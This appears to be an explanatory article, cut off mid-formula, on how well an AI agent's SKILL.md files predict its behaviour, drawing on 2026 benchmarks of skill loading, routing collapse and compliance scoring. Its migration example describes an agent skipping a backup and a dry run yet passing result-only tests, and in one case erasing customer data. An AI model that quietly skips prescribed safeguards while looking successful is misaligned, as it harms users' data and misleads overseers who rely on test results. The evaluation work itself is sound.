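# How well an AI agent's written skills predict what it does

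## What is a written skill, and what does it mean for an agent to follow it?

A skill is a reusable description of how to do a kind of task, stored so that an AI agent can load it while it works. A written skill describes the procedure in ordinary prose, usually in a file named SKILL.md, and a language model reads it and works out what to do. (In a code skill, the procedure is a program that the agent calls.) An agent's skill store is the set of skills installed for it.

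Anyone can open a SKILL.md file, so people naturally use it to predict what an agent will do. A person who reads "back up the database, then apply the change" will expect a backup and then a change. *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), from Claude's developer Anthropic, gives security advice that relies on such predictions. It recommends that anyone who installs a skill from a less trusted source begin by reading its files "to understand what it does". How well the file predicts the agent's behavior is an empirical question, and stating it precisely requires some vocabulary.

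### Agents, harnesses and trajectories

A language model by itself takes in text and produces more text. It becomes an agent when software runs it in a loop and carries out some of its output as actions. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills*, write the loop as oₜ → rₜ → aₜ → oₜ₊₁, where an observation is followed by reasoning about it, an action, and the resulting observation. For a coding agent, the action might be a shell command or a file edit, and the next observation is whatever the computer returns. The loop repeats until the model signals that the task is done.

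The model cannot run shell commands itself, so the software around it, which developers call the harness, runs them. Anthropic counts the tools that the model can call, the place where its commands run, and "context management" as parts of the harness. Anthropic's harness is Claude Code, and OpenAI's is Codex.

The context window is the text that the model can take into account at one time. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The window holds the system prompt (standing instructions that come with the harness), the user's messages, and the actions and observations so far. A skill file on disk cannot influence what the model does next until its text enters the window. When the window fills up, many harnesses replace older material with a summary, which is called compaction.

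A trajectory is the recorded sequence of an agent's actions and what it observed after each one. It is the main evidence about whether the agent followed a skill, because the finished work often looks the same either way.

### From Minecraft programs to SKILL.md

Voyager, a 2023 agent that played Minecraft, kept its skills as code. According to *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a curriculum mechanism proposed increasingly hard tasks, and when the agent succeeded at a new one, its solution became a candidate for the skill library.

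Anthropic's Agent Skills, introduced in 2025, are written mainly in prose, with code optional. Anthropic compared writing a skill to writing an onboarding guide for a new hire. It published the format as an open standard on 18 December 2025. A day later, the software developer Willison (2025), in *Agent Skills*, called the specification "deliciously tiny" and "quite heavily under-specified". Cursor, GitHub and VS Code were among the early adopters, and Willison noted that OpenAI had added skills to the Codex documentation by 20 December. In April 2026, Agent Skills' *Client Showcase* listed 33 products that support the format, including Google's Gemini CLI. According to OpenAI's *Skills*, developers can also use skills through the company's API by uploading them as versioned bundles of files. Many skills already exist. Fan and Lan (2026), in *Skillware*, used a corpus of 138,133 deduplicated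 SKILL.md records from about 20,500 code repositories.

Willison's complaint about under-specification matters for prediction. The standard fixes what goes into a skill's folder. Each harness settles most of what happens afterwards.

### Inside the file

As an invented example, a skill might cover database migrations, which are changes to the structure of a database, such as adding a column to a table of customers.

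```markdown
---
name: database-migration
description: Changes the structure of a production database. Use when
  the user asks to add, remove or alter tables or columns.
---

1. Back up the database with scripts/backup.sh.
2. Do a dry run of the migration on a copy.
3. Apply the migration to the live database.
4. Run the test suite.
5. Record the change in CHANGES.md.
6. Report the outcome to the user.

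If a step fails, read references/rollback.md.
```

The lines between the dashes are metadata. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024, which should cover both what the skill does and when to use it. Everything below the dashes is the body, which can take any format. The standard recommends step-by-step instructions, examples and common edge cases, but one long paragraph is also valid. The numbers 1 to 6 help the reader, but the format doesn't define them as separate steps that a harness could check.

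Besides SKILL.md, the folder can contain scripts the agent runs, reference documents it reads when needed, and assets such as templates. The migration skill has one script and one reference file.

A formal definition helps to show how much of this the model has to supply. Jiang and colleagues define a skill as a tuple S = (C, π, T, R):

- C, the applicability condition, takes the current observation and goal and returns 1 if the skill suits them and 0 if it does not.
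- π, the policy, maps the observation and the history so far to the next action, or to another skill.
- T, the termination condition, returns 1 when the skill has finished.
- R is the callable interface: a name, parameters and a return type.

The definition covers both code and prose. In a SKILL.md file, the description serves as C, but usually no program evaluates it; the model reads a sentence or two and judges whether the skill applies. The body serves as π, but it becomes a mapping only when a model reads the steps in a particular situation. The format has no field for T. Step 6 presumably ends the migration skill, though nothing in the format prevents an agent from ending at step 4. The name in R is the only part of the tuple with a fixed form that a machine can check.

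### How the text reaches the model

Harnesses load a skill in stages, an approach called progressive disclosure. The agent starts with each skill's name and description, which take up about 100 tokens per skill. The body enters the context window when the agent activates the skill, and should be under 5,000 tokens according to the Agent Skills recommendation. The agent then loads scripts, references and assets if the task requires them. Twenty installed skills therefore take up around 2,000 tokens at the start of a session, whereas loading twenty full-length bodies could take up 100,000.

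Anthropic illustrates the order of events with a skill for PDF files. At the start, the context window contains the system prompt, the metadata of every installed skill and the user's message. The model runs a command that reads the PDF skill's SKILL.md. The body of that file mentions a separate file about filling in forms, and the model chooses to read that too. It begins the user's task only after reading both files. The skill also includes a script that extracts form fields, and the agent can run it without reading the script or the PDF into the context window.

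The model, rather than the harness, makes most of the choices involved in using a skill. According to Agent Skills' *How to add skills support to your agent*, most implementations rely on the model's judgment to activate a skill, not on keyword matching. Users can also activate a skill themselves by naming it, which in Claude Code means typing its name after a slash.

### The chain from the file to the result

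A reader can learn about a run from the six steps only if five things happen. Someone must install the skill where the harness will find it. The model must trigger the skill, which means selecting it to load for the task. The text must enter the context window and stay there. The agent must follow the text, and following it must affect the result.

Fan and Lan describe a similar chain, which runs from the specification in the file to its interpretation at runtime, then to the performance in one situation, and finally to the outcome of the task. They separate these stages so that nobody treats a skill's description as evidence of behavior or effectiveness. The five-link version divides the early part of the chain into more steps because failures happen there too.

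Installing a skill is usually simple, but two installed skills can have the same name. Suppose a developer has a database-migration skill in her home directory and her team has committed another with the same name to the project. Agent Skills calls it a universal convention that the project's version overrides the user's. Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, the manual for skills in Claude Code, says the personal version overrides the project's. In Codex, according to OpenAI's *Agent Skills*, both can appear in the skill list. A person who reads the two files therefore cannot tell which procedure is in force without knowing the harness.

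Whether a skill triggers depends on its description, which the model may not see in full. Claude Code limits the list of skills to 1% of the context window. When the list exceeds that limit, it keeps all the names but drops descriptions, starting with the skills the user invokes least. A migration skill that a team needs twice a year is therefore likely to lose the words that would have matched it to a request. Codex allows about 2%, shortens descriptions first, and may leave some skills off the list in very large stores. Even when the list is intact, agents often leave skills unread.

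Loading can fail even after a skill triggers successfully. The skill's body may enter the context window while references/rollback.md stays unread, because the agent decides separately whether to open that file. The loaded text can also disappear. Claude Code inserts a skill's text into the conversation once and does not read the file again on later turns. After compaction, it restores the first 5,000 tokens of each skill used in the session, starting with the most recently used, within a shared budget of 25,000 tokens. Five skills of at least 5,000 tokens each use up that budget, so a sixth, used less recently, is dropped. Agent Skills warns that such a loss produces no visible error and the model continues without the instructions.

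The agent must then follow the skill, which the other links only make possible. Anthropic cautions skill authors that a trigger shows only that the model found the skill. Its troubleshooting advice covers skills that never trigger, skills that trigger too often, and skills that the model follows at first and then stops following, which suggests that these problems occur in practice.

The share of runs in which the text governs the agent's actions is the product of these rates, P(I) × P(G given I) × P(L given I and G) × P(F given I, G and L), where I, G, L and F stand for installed, triggered, loaded and followed. If, for illustration, each factor were 0.9, the product would be about 0.66, so a reader who assumed that the text governed the agent's actions would be wrong about a third of the time, even though each rate looks high. The product does not estimate how often the task succeeds, because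 an agent that never opens the migration skill may still migrate the database correctly.

### Followed, succeeded, or both

A table helps explain that last possibility. Suppose a user asks the agent to add a column to the customer table. The run succeeds if the column exists afterwards and the application's tests pass.

| | The migration succeeded | The migration failed |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent followed the skill** | It carries out all six steps in order. The column exists and the tests pass. | It carries out all six steps in order. The dry run works on the small copy, but the live table is far larger and the change times out. |
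| **The agent did not follow the skill** | It applies the change at once, runs the tests and reports. It makes no backup and does no dry run. The column exists and the tests pass. | It applies the change at once, and a mistake in the command erases customer data. There is no backup to restore. |

A test that checks only results inspects the database, runs the application's tests and returns a pass or a fail. It can't distinguish the careful run from the lucky one, the two cells in the table's left-hand column, because both add the same new column to the database and pass the same tests. If 80 out of 100 runs pass, the number that followed the skill could be 75 or 5.

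The omitted steps in the lower left cell, a backup and a dry run, are precautions. When nothing goes wrong, they don't change the final state of the database. They matter only in runs like the one in the lower right cell. A test that checks only results is therefore worst at detecting omissions of the steps that a cautious reader of the skill most likely cares about, and an agent can skip them for months with a perfect score. In the right-hand column, a developer who sees only that a run failed may rewrite the skill's instructions when the agent never carried them out.

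One can improve the test by checking for something a step leaves behind, such as a backup file. But some steps, such as a dry run on a temporary copy, may leave nothing. The agent could also have made the backup after applying the change, which makes it useless for undoing the damage. Ruling that out requires checking timestamps or, more generally, the trajectory.

"Followed" is also a less precise word than the table suggests. An agent that does four of the six steps has a compliance of 67%, where compliance is the share of the skill's requirements that it met. If it makes its backup with the database's built-in snapshot command instead of scripts/backup.sh, somebody has to decide whether step 1 counts. An agent may also do what the skill says without the skill being the reason. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the agent's ordinary cycle as gathering context, taking action and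 verifying results, so it might well have run the test suite with no skill installed. Testing this requires paired runs, with the skill and without it.

### Actions, order and results

A person who reads the migration skill may want to predict which actions the agent will take, their order, or their result. The reader can predict one of these correctly and still be wrong about the others.

The skill lists six steps, but a trajectory may contain dozens of commands, because "back up the database" leaves the model to find the database, obtain the password and check the disk space. Anthropic advises skill writers to state what to do and leave out how and why, since every line of a loaded skill takes up space for the rest of the session. A reader can therefore expect a backup somewhere in the trajectory without knowing that the agent will restart a server to make it.

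The skill lists its six steps in one of 720 possible orders, and an agent may complete them all in a different one. Some departures are harmless, such as recording the change after reporting it. Others defeat the skill's purpose, such as backing up the database after changing it, yet a checklist of actions would still mark all six steps as done. A useful prediction about order covers the few constraints that matter. Here, the backup and the dry run must come before the change to the live database, and the tests must come after it.

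The result depends on things the file leaves out, such as the size of the live table and whether the model writes the migration command correctly. Someone who has watched the same model add columns to the same database a hundred times could probably predict the result well without reading the skill, but still wouldn't know whether a backup exists.

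## Does the agent load the right skill, or any?

Suppose the database-migration skill is in the right folder and the model can see its whole description. When a user asks the agent to add a column to the customer table, the agent may ignore the skill store and write the migration from general knowledge, or it may work from a related skill, such as one for documenting table layouts. The agent may also open the migration skill when the task doesn't call for it. For example, a user might ask for a short email telling colleagues about last week's migration, and the agent might open the skill, whose first step is to back up the production database.

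Each error misleads a reader of the skill store differently. If the agent loads nothing, what happens to the database depends on its trained habits, and the reader learns very little from the file. If it loads the wrong skill, a different written procedure from the one the reader studied shapes the run. If it loads a skill that does not apply, the run may contain steps that nobody would expect from the request.

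### Skills that go unread

*OpenSkillEval* (Ying, Ai and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 677 tasks generated from real material such as existing websites and public datasets. Each task calls for a slide deck, a website, a poster, a chart or a report. The researchers collected 30 popular community skills for this kind of work and installed the relevant one for each task, but didn't mention it to the agent. In a random sample of 100 tasks per agent, the agents opened SKILL.md in about 48% of cases on average. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the best overall score for finished work among the ten models, opened it in about 20%.

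When Ying and colleagues added a line to each task ordering the agent to use the skill, the average rose to 94%, and agents opened the file after 3.3 steps instead of 4.4. This suggests that the agents could already access the files without the order. But the order did not make the agents follow the skills fully. An AI judge split the skills into steps, compared these with the trajectories, and found that agents skipped some steps and acted against others even after reading them.

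Even when ordered to read the skill, Claude Opus 4.6 did so less often than several other agents. It read the skill for more than 95% of slide decks but for fewer than half of the charts and reports, and it spent more steps studying the task before opening the skill file. Ying and colleagues interpret this to mean that the model consults a skill when it expects the skill to help. The pattern is consistent with that interpretation but doesn't show that the model's expectation was correct.

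Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SKILL-USE*, recorded much higher rates for some models. Their benchmark has 79 real skills and 177 tasks in areas such as software development, databases and document processing. They kept only skills with requirements that an agent would be unlikely to meet by accident. They hid the skill, asked whether a strong model would meet each requirement anyway, and dropped the requirements it would meet. The prompts read like ordinary requests and leave out the procedure that the skill prescribes.

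They ran eight models in both Claude Code and Codex. The table gives the share of runs in which each model opened the target skill.

| Model | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94% | 88% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 83% | 86% |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 45% | 68% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 34% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 32% | 65% |
| GLM-5.1 | 32% | 71% |

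For the last three models, the chance of opening the skill roughly doubles from one harness to the other, although the skill, the task and the model stay the same. This may be partly because Claude Code has a dedicated tool for invoking skills, while Codex lists a file path and leaves the model to open the file like any other. In Claude Code, the models that seldom opened a skill followed it about as closely, once it was open, as the models that nearly always did, so a low opening rate doesn't imply that a model follows skills poorly.

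Claude Opus 4.6 opened a fifth of the skills in one study, while its successors opened over 90% in another. The newer versions may use skills more readily, but the tasks probably matter more. *Lost in Implicit Routing* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) tested Opus 4.6 on 37 tasks from SkillsBench, a benchmark whose tasks come with hand-picked skills and automatic tests of the result. With no other skills installed, the model loaded 81% of the skills that the tasks needed. Those tasks include specialist work such as earthquake analysis and energy-market pricing, whereas a strong model can draw a chart without a skill.

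This is a guess, since none of these studies varied how familiar the work was while keeping everything else fixed. If it is right, agents are least likely to load skills for work the model can already do in its own way, such as adding a column to a table.

### Opening a skill that does not apply

Han and colleagues also wrote 53 tasks that share a topic with a skill but don't call for its procedure, and ran six of the models on them in Claude Code. The models agreed on all but nine tasks. None opened the skill when the request contained a clear sign that it didn't apply, such as the name of a different software framework. But all six opened it for some document-writing requests whose subject matched the skill, which is the mistake in the email example above.

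The models differed on nine tasks, including a Go release note, a Python email and a warehouse inventory note. On these tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each opened an unneeded skill seven times. They also have the two highest triggering rates in the Claude Code column. Across the six models, using skills well had a negative rank correlation with leaving inapplicable ones alone.

Six models and nine decisive tasks are weak evidence for a general rule, but a simple mechanism could produce this result. A model that opens a skill whenever the topic overlaps even slightly will rarely miss one it needs and will often open one it doesn't, without being any better or worse at telling the two cases apart. A high triggering rate may therefore reflect a low threshold for opening skills rather than good judgment. Distinguishing these explanations requires testing both tasks that need the skill and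 tasks that don't.

### What happens as the library grows

Han and colleagues used the same benchmark for a small test of library size, installing the target skill either alone or with 9, 19 or 29 randomly chosen distractors. Agents opened the target skill less often with ten skills installed than with one, and the drop was clearest for the weaker models. Going from ten skills to thirty made little difference. When an agent failed to open the target skill, it nearly always opened no skill at all. Agents chose a distractor in at most a few percent of runs, mainly one with a broad description, such as the skills for test-driven development and software architecture.

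The absolute rates in this test deserve some caution. Han and colleagues report that all the models mostly found the target when it was the only skill installed, which is hard to reconcile with the table above, where rates in the same harness are about a third. The drop from one skill to ten is easier to trust because larger studies also found drops.

Liu and colleagues tested 82 SkillsBench tasks with up to 1,000 distractor skills installed. They kept the skills each task needed and added irrelevant ones, drawn at random from over 20,000 that they had downloaded from a skill market. Three open-weight models (GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5) attempted every task three times at each number of distractors.

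| Irrelevant skills added | Needed skills loaded | Runs that loaded no skill | Tasks solved in at least one of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.6% | 9.3% | 51.6% |
| 10 | 68.2% | 12.7% | 54.3% |
| 100 | 53.3% | 27.3% | 49.4% |
| 1,000 | 27.4% | 51.6% | 38.6% |

Liu and colleagues call this routing collapse. The agents mostly failed to load the right skills, rather than replacing them with wrong ones. Even with 1,000 distractors, they loaded a skill from outside the needed set in only about 7% of runs, and about half of those involved a near-duplicate of a needed skill, such as pdf-reader in place of pdf. The collapse also occurred on tasks that need exactly one skill, where the share loaded fell from 91.9% to 38.0%.

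Someone who watches only the results could miss most of this and believe that the skill store is working. As the number of distractors rose from 0 to 100, the share of needed skills loaded fell by 20 percentage points, but the share of tasks solved fell by only about two. Claude Opus 4.6 is the extreme case. On the 37 tasks that Liu and colleagues could afford to run with it, the share of needed skills it loaded fell from 81.3% to 30.9% as the library grew to 1,000 distractors, while the share of tasks it solved fell from 64.9% to 62.2%.

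Not every model stops loading skills as the library grows. Song and Wei (2026), in *More Skills, Worse Agents?*, ran Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on SkillsBench tasks, first with only the helpful skills installed and then with libraries of 52, 102 and 202 skills. With the largest library, Haiku loaded nothing in 66% of runs, up from 19%, and loaded a distractor in only 5%. Sonnet loaded nothing in 5% of runs and a distractor in 14%. When a prediction based on a skill in a large library is wrong, the reason will usually be that Haiku loaded nothing, whereas Sonnet will more often have loaded a distractor.

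The two models also had different pass rates when they loaded no skills. Haiku passed 3% of those runs with the largest library. Sonnet passed eight of its ten, so it may have been skipping skills on tasks it could do without them, though ten runs are too few to tell.

### Three explanations for the decline

One explanation is that a larger library contains more skills with similar descriptions, and the model confuses them. A second is that even descriptions unlike those of the skills the task needs interfere, because each is a small conditional instruction ("use this when...") that competes with the user's request. A third is that models may handle long inputs less reliably, whatever they contain.

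Similarity between skills can alone cause an agent to choose the wrong one. In *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, Li (2026) gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini lists of invented skills and asked them only to pick the right one for a request. Each base skill had zero, one or two competitors, whose descriptions sounded similar but whose operations differed. For a skill that adds numbers, a competitor might compute their average. With no competitors, both models chose correctly every time, even from 20 skills. When Li kept the list at 20 but filled it with pairs of similar skills, accuracy fell by 18 to 30%. With two competitors per skill, it fell by 17 to 63%, and the drop was larger for GPT-4o-mini. With ten base skills and two competitors each, GPT-4o chose correctly 70% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 37%.

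Li also varied the size of a mixed library and fitted a curve to the results:

accuracy ≈ α / (1 + (N/κ)^γ)

Here N is the number of skills, α is the accuracy in a small library, κ is the library size at which accuracy falls to half of α, and γ sets how steep the decline is. The fitted κ was about 84 for GPT-4o and 92 for GPT-4o-mini. Accuracy stayed above 90% up to about 20 skills and fell to about 20% at 200.

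These numbers look far worse than those of Liu and colleagues, whose models picked out 74% of the needed skills from among 1,000 irrelevant ones when selecting skills was their only task. The difference is probably that Li's library held many similar skills, with five variants in each of 40 categories, while Liu and colleagues drew theirs at random from a public market, where few are so alike. Li's models are also older, and they had to name one skill where Liu and colleagues allowed up to five. The number of skills in a library is therefore a poor predictor of confusion, since two migration skills with nearly the same description may cause more errors than fifty unrelated skills.

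Making the list much longer without adding skills had little effect on accuracy in another of Li's experiments, which tested length only incidentally. Li included each skill's instructions in the list and varied them from about 30 tokens to about 300. At 150 skills, that adds some 40,000 tokens, yet the accuracy curves largely overlapped.

Song and Wei approached the question by splitting the drop in pass rate into two parts. They sorted runs into those that loaded nothing (n), those that loaded only helpful skills (o), and those that loaded at least one distractor (m). If π is the share of runs of each type and ρ is the pass rate within the type, the overall pass rate is

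p = πₙρₙ + πₘρₘ + πₒρₒ

With only the helpful skills installed, m cannot occur. Marking the values from that condition with a star, they define the effect of context as

Δcontext = π\*ₙ(ρ\*ₙ − ρₙ) + π\*ₒ(ρ\*ₒ − ρₒ)

The context effect is the drop in pass rate calculated by holding the agent's choices at their small-library values and letting only the pass rates change. The rest of the drop, called skill shadowing, comes from changes in what the agent loads. When the library grew to 202 skills, the pass rate fell from 0.12 to 0.07 in runs that loaded nothing and from 0.52 to 0.45 in runs that loaded only helpful skills. When the library held only the helpful skills, 12% of runs loaded nothing and 88% loaded only helpful skills. The context effect is therefore 0.12 × 0.05 + 0.88 × 0.07, or about 0.07. The total drop was 0.21, which leaves 0.14 for shadowing.

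Song and Wei's data support a weaker claim than their conclusion that selection, rather than the enlarged context, is the main bottleneck. The 95% interval for the context effect runs from −0.13 to 0.25, so the effect could be zero or larger than the shadowing effect. For Sonnet alone, the ranking reverses, with point estimates of 0.11 for context and 0.04 for shadowing, but neither is distinguishable from zero.

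"Shadowing" covers runs in which the agent picks a similar skill over the right one, as the word suggests, and also runs in which it loads nothing. In a task about counting coins in a video of a Mario game, for example, agents repeatedly chose a skill called video-frame-extraction over the helpful skills. But runs that load nothing account for most of Haiku's lost skill use. A long list of skills might discourage an agent from opening any of them, and the decomposition would count that as shadowing too. It shows that the harm occurs when the agent chooses what to load, but doesn't identify the cause.

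In a masking experiment on ten tasks with 1,000 irrelevant skills, Liu and colleagues replaced the name, description and location of each one with placeholders of about the same length. Agents loaded 73.5% of the needed skills when there were no extra skills, 18.6% when the irrelevant skills were listed in full, and 63.9% when they were masked. Since masking barely changed the list's length, length alone cannot explain the drop. Masking only the descriptions worked about as well as masking everything (63.3%), while masking only the names raised the rate to 43.7%.

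The result shows less clearly whether similar or irrelevant descriptions cause the problem. Masking leaves only the needed skills readable in a list of placeholders, so it removes both kinds of distractor and makes the needed skills stand out. But the distractors were drawn at random, and agents seldom loaded one by mistake, so confusion between similar skills is unlikely to be the main reason that over half of the runs loaded nothing.

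Agents identify fewer of the right skills when they also have to do the task. Liu and colleagues gave the models the full list with 1,000 distractors and asked only which skills the task needed. GLM-5 named 82.5% of them, but it loaded only 20.9% when doing the task with an equally long and confusing list. Telling agents to consider skills before starting work raised the share loaded on the ten tasks from 18.6% to 44.6%. Even then, their opening plans named only 39.9% of the needed skills, compared with 70.6% when choosing skills was the whole job. In one run, GLM-5 said it would load three skills for a cruise-control simulation, but it opened only the first and failed the task.

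Together, the experiments suggest that similar descriptions explain wrong choices well, as do irrelevant descriptions, combined with the agent's tendency to go straight to the task, for runs that load no skill. Length has the weakest support as a cause of bad choices, though it may still impair the agent's work after a good choice.

### Choosing before the work starts

If agents choose skills badly while working on a task, one remedy is to choose for them. Han and colleagues tested the simplest version of this in Codex by inserting the skill's full text into the agent's initial instructions. Models then used the skill more often, especially those that seldom opened skills unprompted. When a model used the skill both with and without preloading, its overall score barely changed. The skills that gained most had opaque names, such as tdd and moltbook-validator. Preloading only works if somebody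 already knows which skill the task needs.

Preselection removes that condition by having a separate step read the task and the skill list, then pass the agent a shortlist. Liu and colleagues compared three ways of shortlisting up to five skills. In the first, a language model chooses from the complete list. In the second, a search system scores how close each skill's description is in meaning to the task and returns the closest skills. In the third, the hybrid method, a model writes several search queries and then chooses from what the searches return. These are the results with 1,000 irrelevant skills.

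| Method | Needed skills loaded | Tasks solved in at least one of three runs | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent chooses while working | 27.4% | 38.6% | 1,966,000 |
| Model chooses first | 62.0% | 51.6% | 547,000 |
| Search | 58.6% | 46.5% | 503,000 |
| Hybrid | 67.1% | 52.8% | 554,000 |

All three methods recover much of the loss and use far fewer tokens, because the agent no longer has to process 1,000 descriptions at every step. With 10,000 irrelevant skills, the agent using the hybrid method still loaded 55.2% of the skills it needed and solved 50.4% of tasks. The hybrid method is the slowest of the three, with a median wait of 41 seconds before the agent begins when there are 1,000 skills.

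The main weakness of a fixed shortlist is that it can leave out a skill the task turns out to need. The tasks needed 2.52 skills on average, and with 1,000 distractors the shortlists contained between 1.78 and 1.97 of them. The agent can also ignore the shortlist, and did so in around a tenth of runs. A side benefit of preselection is that anyone trying to predict a run can read the shortlist before the work begins.

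Preselection is less accurate when some of the candidate skills closely resemble the right one. In *SkillGate*, Li, Jiao and colleagues (2026) built lists of 16 skills. One was right for the task, five were deliberately misleading (on the right topic but doing the wrong thing), and ten came from a public library. A search model that scored each candidate separately put the right skill first in 27% of cases, and a language model with 27 billion parameters did so in 69%.

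But more accurate selection did not reliably make the agent more successful. Li and colleagues gave each selector's choice to the same 9-billion-parameter agent. With the 27-billion-parameter selector, the agent succeeded in 36.8% of trials, about the same as the 37.1% when it chose for itself. With a smaller selector that was right less often (60%), it succeeded in 40.7%. These differences are small enough to be partly noise. When the agent saw only the correct skill every time, it succeeded in 48.2% of trials, so good selection can help, but the selectors achieved little of that improvement.

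### Training the choice itself

The other remedy is to train the agent to choose better. Scale alone does not seem to be enough. Li and colleagues tested six large models on the same lists of 16 skills, and all of them opened the right skill in fewer than half of the trials. Kimi-K2.6 did best, opening the right skill in 46% of trials and a misleading one in 21%.

Li and colleagues explain why ordinary reinforcement learning is poor at teaching an agent to choose the right skill. The agent attempts a task several times, each attempt receives a score, and training makes every token in the better-than-average attempts more likely and every token in the worse ones less likely. The tokens that name a skill make up a median of 0.14% of a trajectory, so they carry almost none of the training signal, and the signal they do carry often discourages the right choice. If the agent correctly opens the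 migration skill but then gets the migration command wrong, the attempt fails and training makes the correct choice less likely. In a run of 12,800 training trajectories, this happened to nearly two in five of those that had opened the right skill. Yet among attempts at the same task, those that opened the right skill succeeded 11.2 percentage points more often.

SkillGate, their method, separates the two kinds of credit. The outcome of the task no longer affects the command that opens a skill. That command gets its own score, u, which is 1 if the agent opened exactly one skill and it was the right one, and 0 otherwise. Training then uses the difference from the average over all the skill readings in the group of attempts:

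A(a) = u(a) − mean of u over the group

If four attempts each open one skill and only one attempt opens the right skill, that reading gets 0.75 and the other three get −0.25 each. The values sum to zero, so training favors one skill name over another without favoring more or less reading in general. Requiring the agent to open exactly one skill stops it from earning credit by opening them all.

Li and colleagues trained the 9-billion-parameter agent this way and, for comparison, trained a copy on task outcomes alone for the same number of steps.

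| | Opened the right skill | Opened a misleading skill | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 37.9% | 61.8% | 40.8% |
| Trained on outcomes alone | 54.3% | 69.6% | 47.0% |
| Trained with SkillGate | 83.9% | 21.8% | 53.2% |

Outcome training made the agent read more skills of both kinds, whereas SkillGate training made it distinguish between them. Simply telling the untrained agent to read only one skill had barely changed its choices. The results for each trained agent come from a single training run, so the exact margins may change if the training is repeated, but the shift in what the agent reads is too large to dismiss.

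In *Skill or Skip?*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) train a model to decide whether to invoke a skill at all, by teaching it preferences between invoking and skipping. Li and colleagues adapted the method to their lists and got a smaller improvement. The adapted agent opened the right skill in 66.1% of trials but opened a misleading one in 51.8%, and it succeeded in 46.2%. Their version teaches the model to prefer the right skill to each misleading one and leaves out the option of skipping, so it is a poor test of the original idea.

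SkillGate also gives an agent no credit for opening no skill, even when that is the correct choice. It needs training tasks whose correct skill is already known, and every list the agent chooses from contains that skill. The method can teach an agent to pick the migration skill from among similar ones, but it gives the agent no reason to leave that skill closed when the user only wants an email.

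## How much of a loaded skill does the agent carry out?

An agent that has opened the database-migration skill has all six steps in its context window, but may carry out only some of them. It might back up the database, apply the change and run the tests, but skip the dry run and the update to CHANGES.md. To measure how much of a skill the agent carries out, researchers must decide what the skill requires and what evidence shows that the agent did it, and both decisions affect the result.

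### Turning a skill into a checklist

Han and colleagues, who measured how often eight models opened the right skill, also wrote a hidden checklist for each of their 177 tasks. The checklists contain 1,314 items in total, with 3 to 16 per task. The skill score counts only the requirements and prohibitions that come from the skill itself. It leaves out items about whether the agent produced what the user wanted.

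The evaluation excludes requirements that a strong model would meet anyway, so an agent asked to limit traffic to a web service gets no credit for merely setting a limit. It gets credit for setting the limit per user rather than per network address, if the skill prescribes that. In the migration skill, this filter would probably remove "run the test suite" and keep "record the change in CHANGES.md".

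An agent with a compliance of 0.6 may do much more than 60% of what the skill describes, because the checklist omits steps the agent would have taken without the skill. But the guidelines for writing checklists also call for giving less weight to items that every model fails, which raises the scores. Because the scores depend on these choices, comparing models on the same checklist is safer than relying on absolute scores.

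Each item i has a weight wᵢ, and φᵢ is 1 if the agent met the requirement, or avoided the prohibited action, and 0 otherwise. Compliance C is the weighted share of requirements met, and boundary B is the weighted share of prohibitions respected:

C = Σ wᵢφᵢ / Σ wᵢ, summed over the requirements

B = Σ wᵢφᵢ / Σ wᵢ, summed over the prohibitions

The combined score is

SU = g × (0.7C + 0.3B)

where g is 1 if the agent opened the skill and 0 if it did not. Suppose the migration checklist gives a weight of 1 to using the backup script, 1 to the dry run and 0.5 to updating CHANGES.md, and contains one prohibition, against deleting columns. An agent that skips only the dry run has a compliance of 1.5/2.5, or 0.6, and a boundary of 1, so its combined score is 0.72. If it had done exactly the same things without opening the skill, its combined score would be 0.

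Other researchers measure compliance differently. The judge in *SkillCoach* (2026) marks each step as completed, partial, missing, wrong or not needed, so a superficial dry run is marked differently from a skipped one. *SIGIL* (2026) counts only the requirements that apply in the situation, checks that they were met in the prescribed order, and fails any requirement left unmet because the run was cut short. A compliance score of 0.6 may therefore mean different things in different papers.

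### How the checking can go wrong

Where they could, Han and colleagues used fixed rules, with a program inspecting the files the agent produced or searching the commands it ran. Some early rules also searched the agent's commentary and gave credit when the agent merely mentioned a filename, so the researchers restricted the search to the commands.

Where no rule would work, the researchers used GPT-5.4 as a judge. They gave it one requirement at a time, with a yes-or-no question and the relevant evidence. It judged each item twice, and if the answers differed, they had it judge the item again. When they rescored 83 runs three times, a single run's compliance score still varied with a standard deviation of about 0.12. Averaging over a hundred tasks makes this noise small, but the score for any one run is approximate.

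A judge can also be consistent and wrong. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compares ways of scoring agents on tau2-bench, a benchmark with its own automatic scoring. It reports that a judge agreed with itself 98.2% of the time but with the benchmark's scoring only 56.2% of the time. The paper also cites Mohammadi's finding that judges caught 45% of the defects in runs whose final answer was correct. A run of the migration skill that skips the backup and still succeeds has this kind of defect.

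The best reported agreement with people is much higher. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 judged 941 decisions about runs by Claude Opus 4.8 and agreed with human judgments on 96% of them. Two runs of the judge disagreed with each other about as often as either disagreed with the human. Long trajectories seem to be harder to judge. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared judges with human annotators on 200 samples from coding agents. The judges did well on narrow questions, such as those about file reading, but struggled with instruction following, which required tracking every action through a long log.

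Raw agreement can also mislead when one answer is much more common than the other. *AgentLTL* (2026) compares a judge with an automatic check of whether the agent's recorded actions support its answers. The two agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 trajectories. But the judge approved only 6.4% of the answers and the automatic check 20.9%, so they would have agreed about 75% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is

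κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

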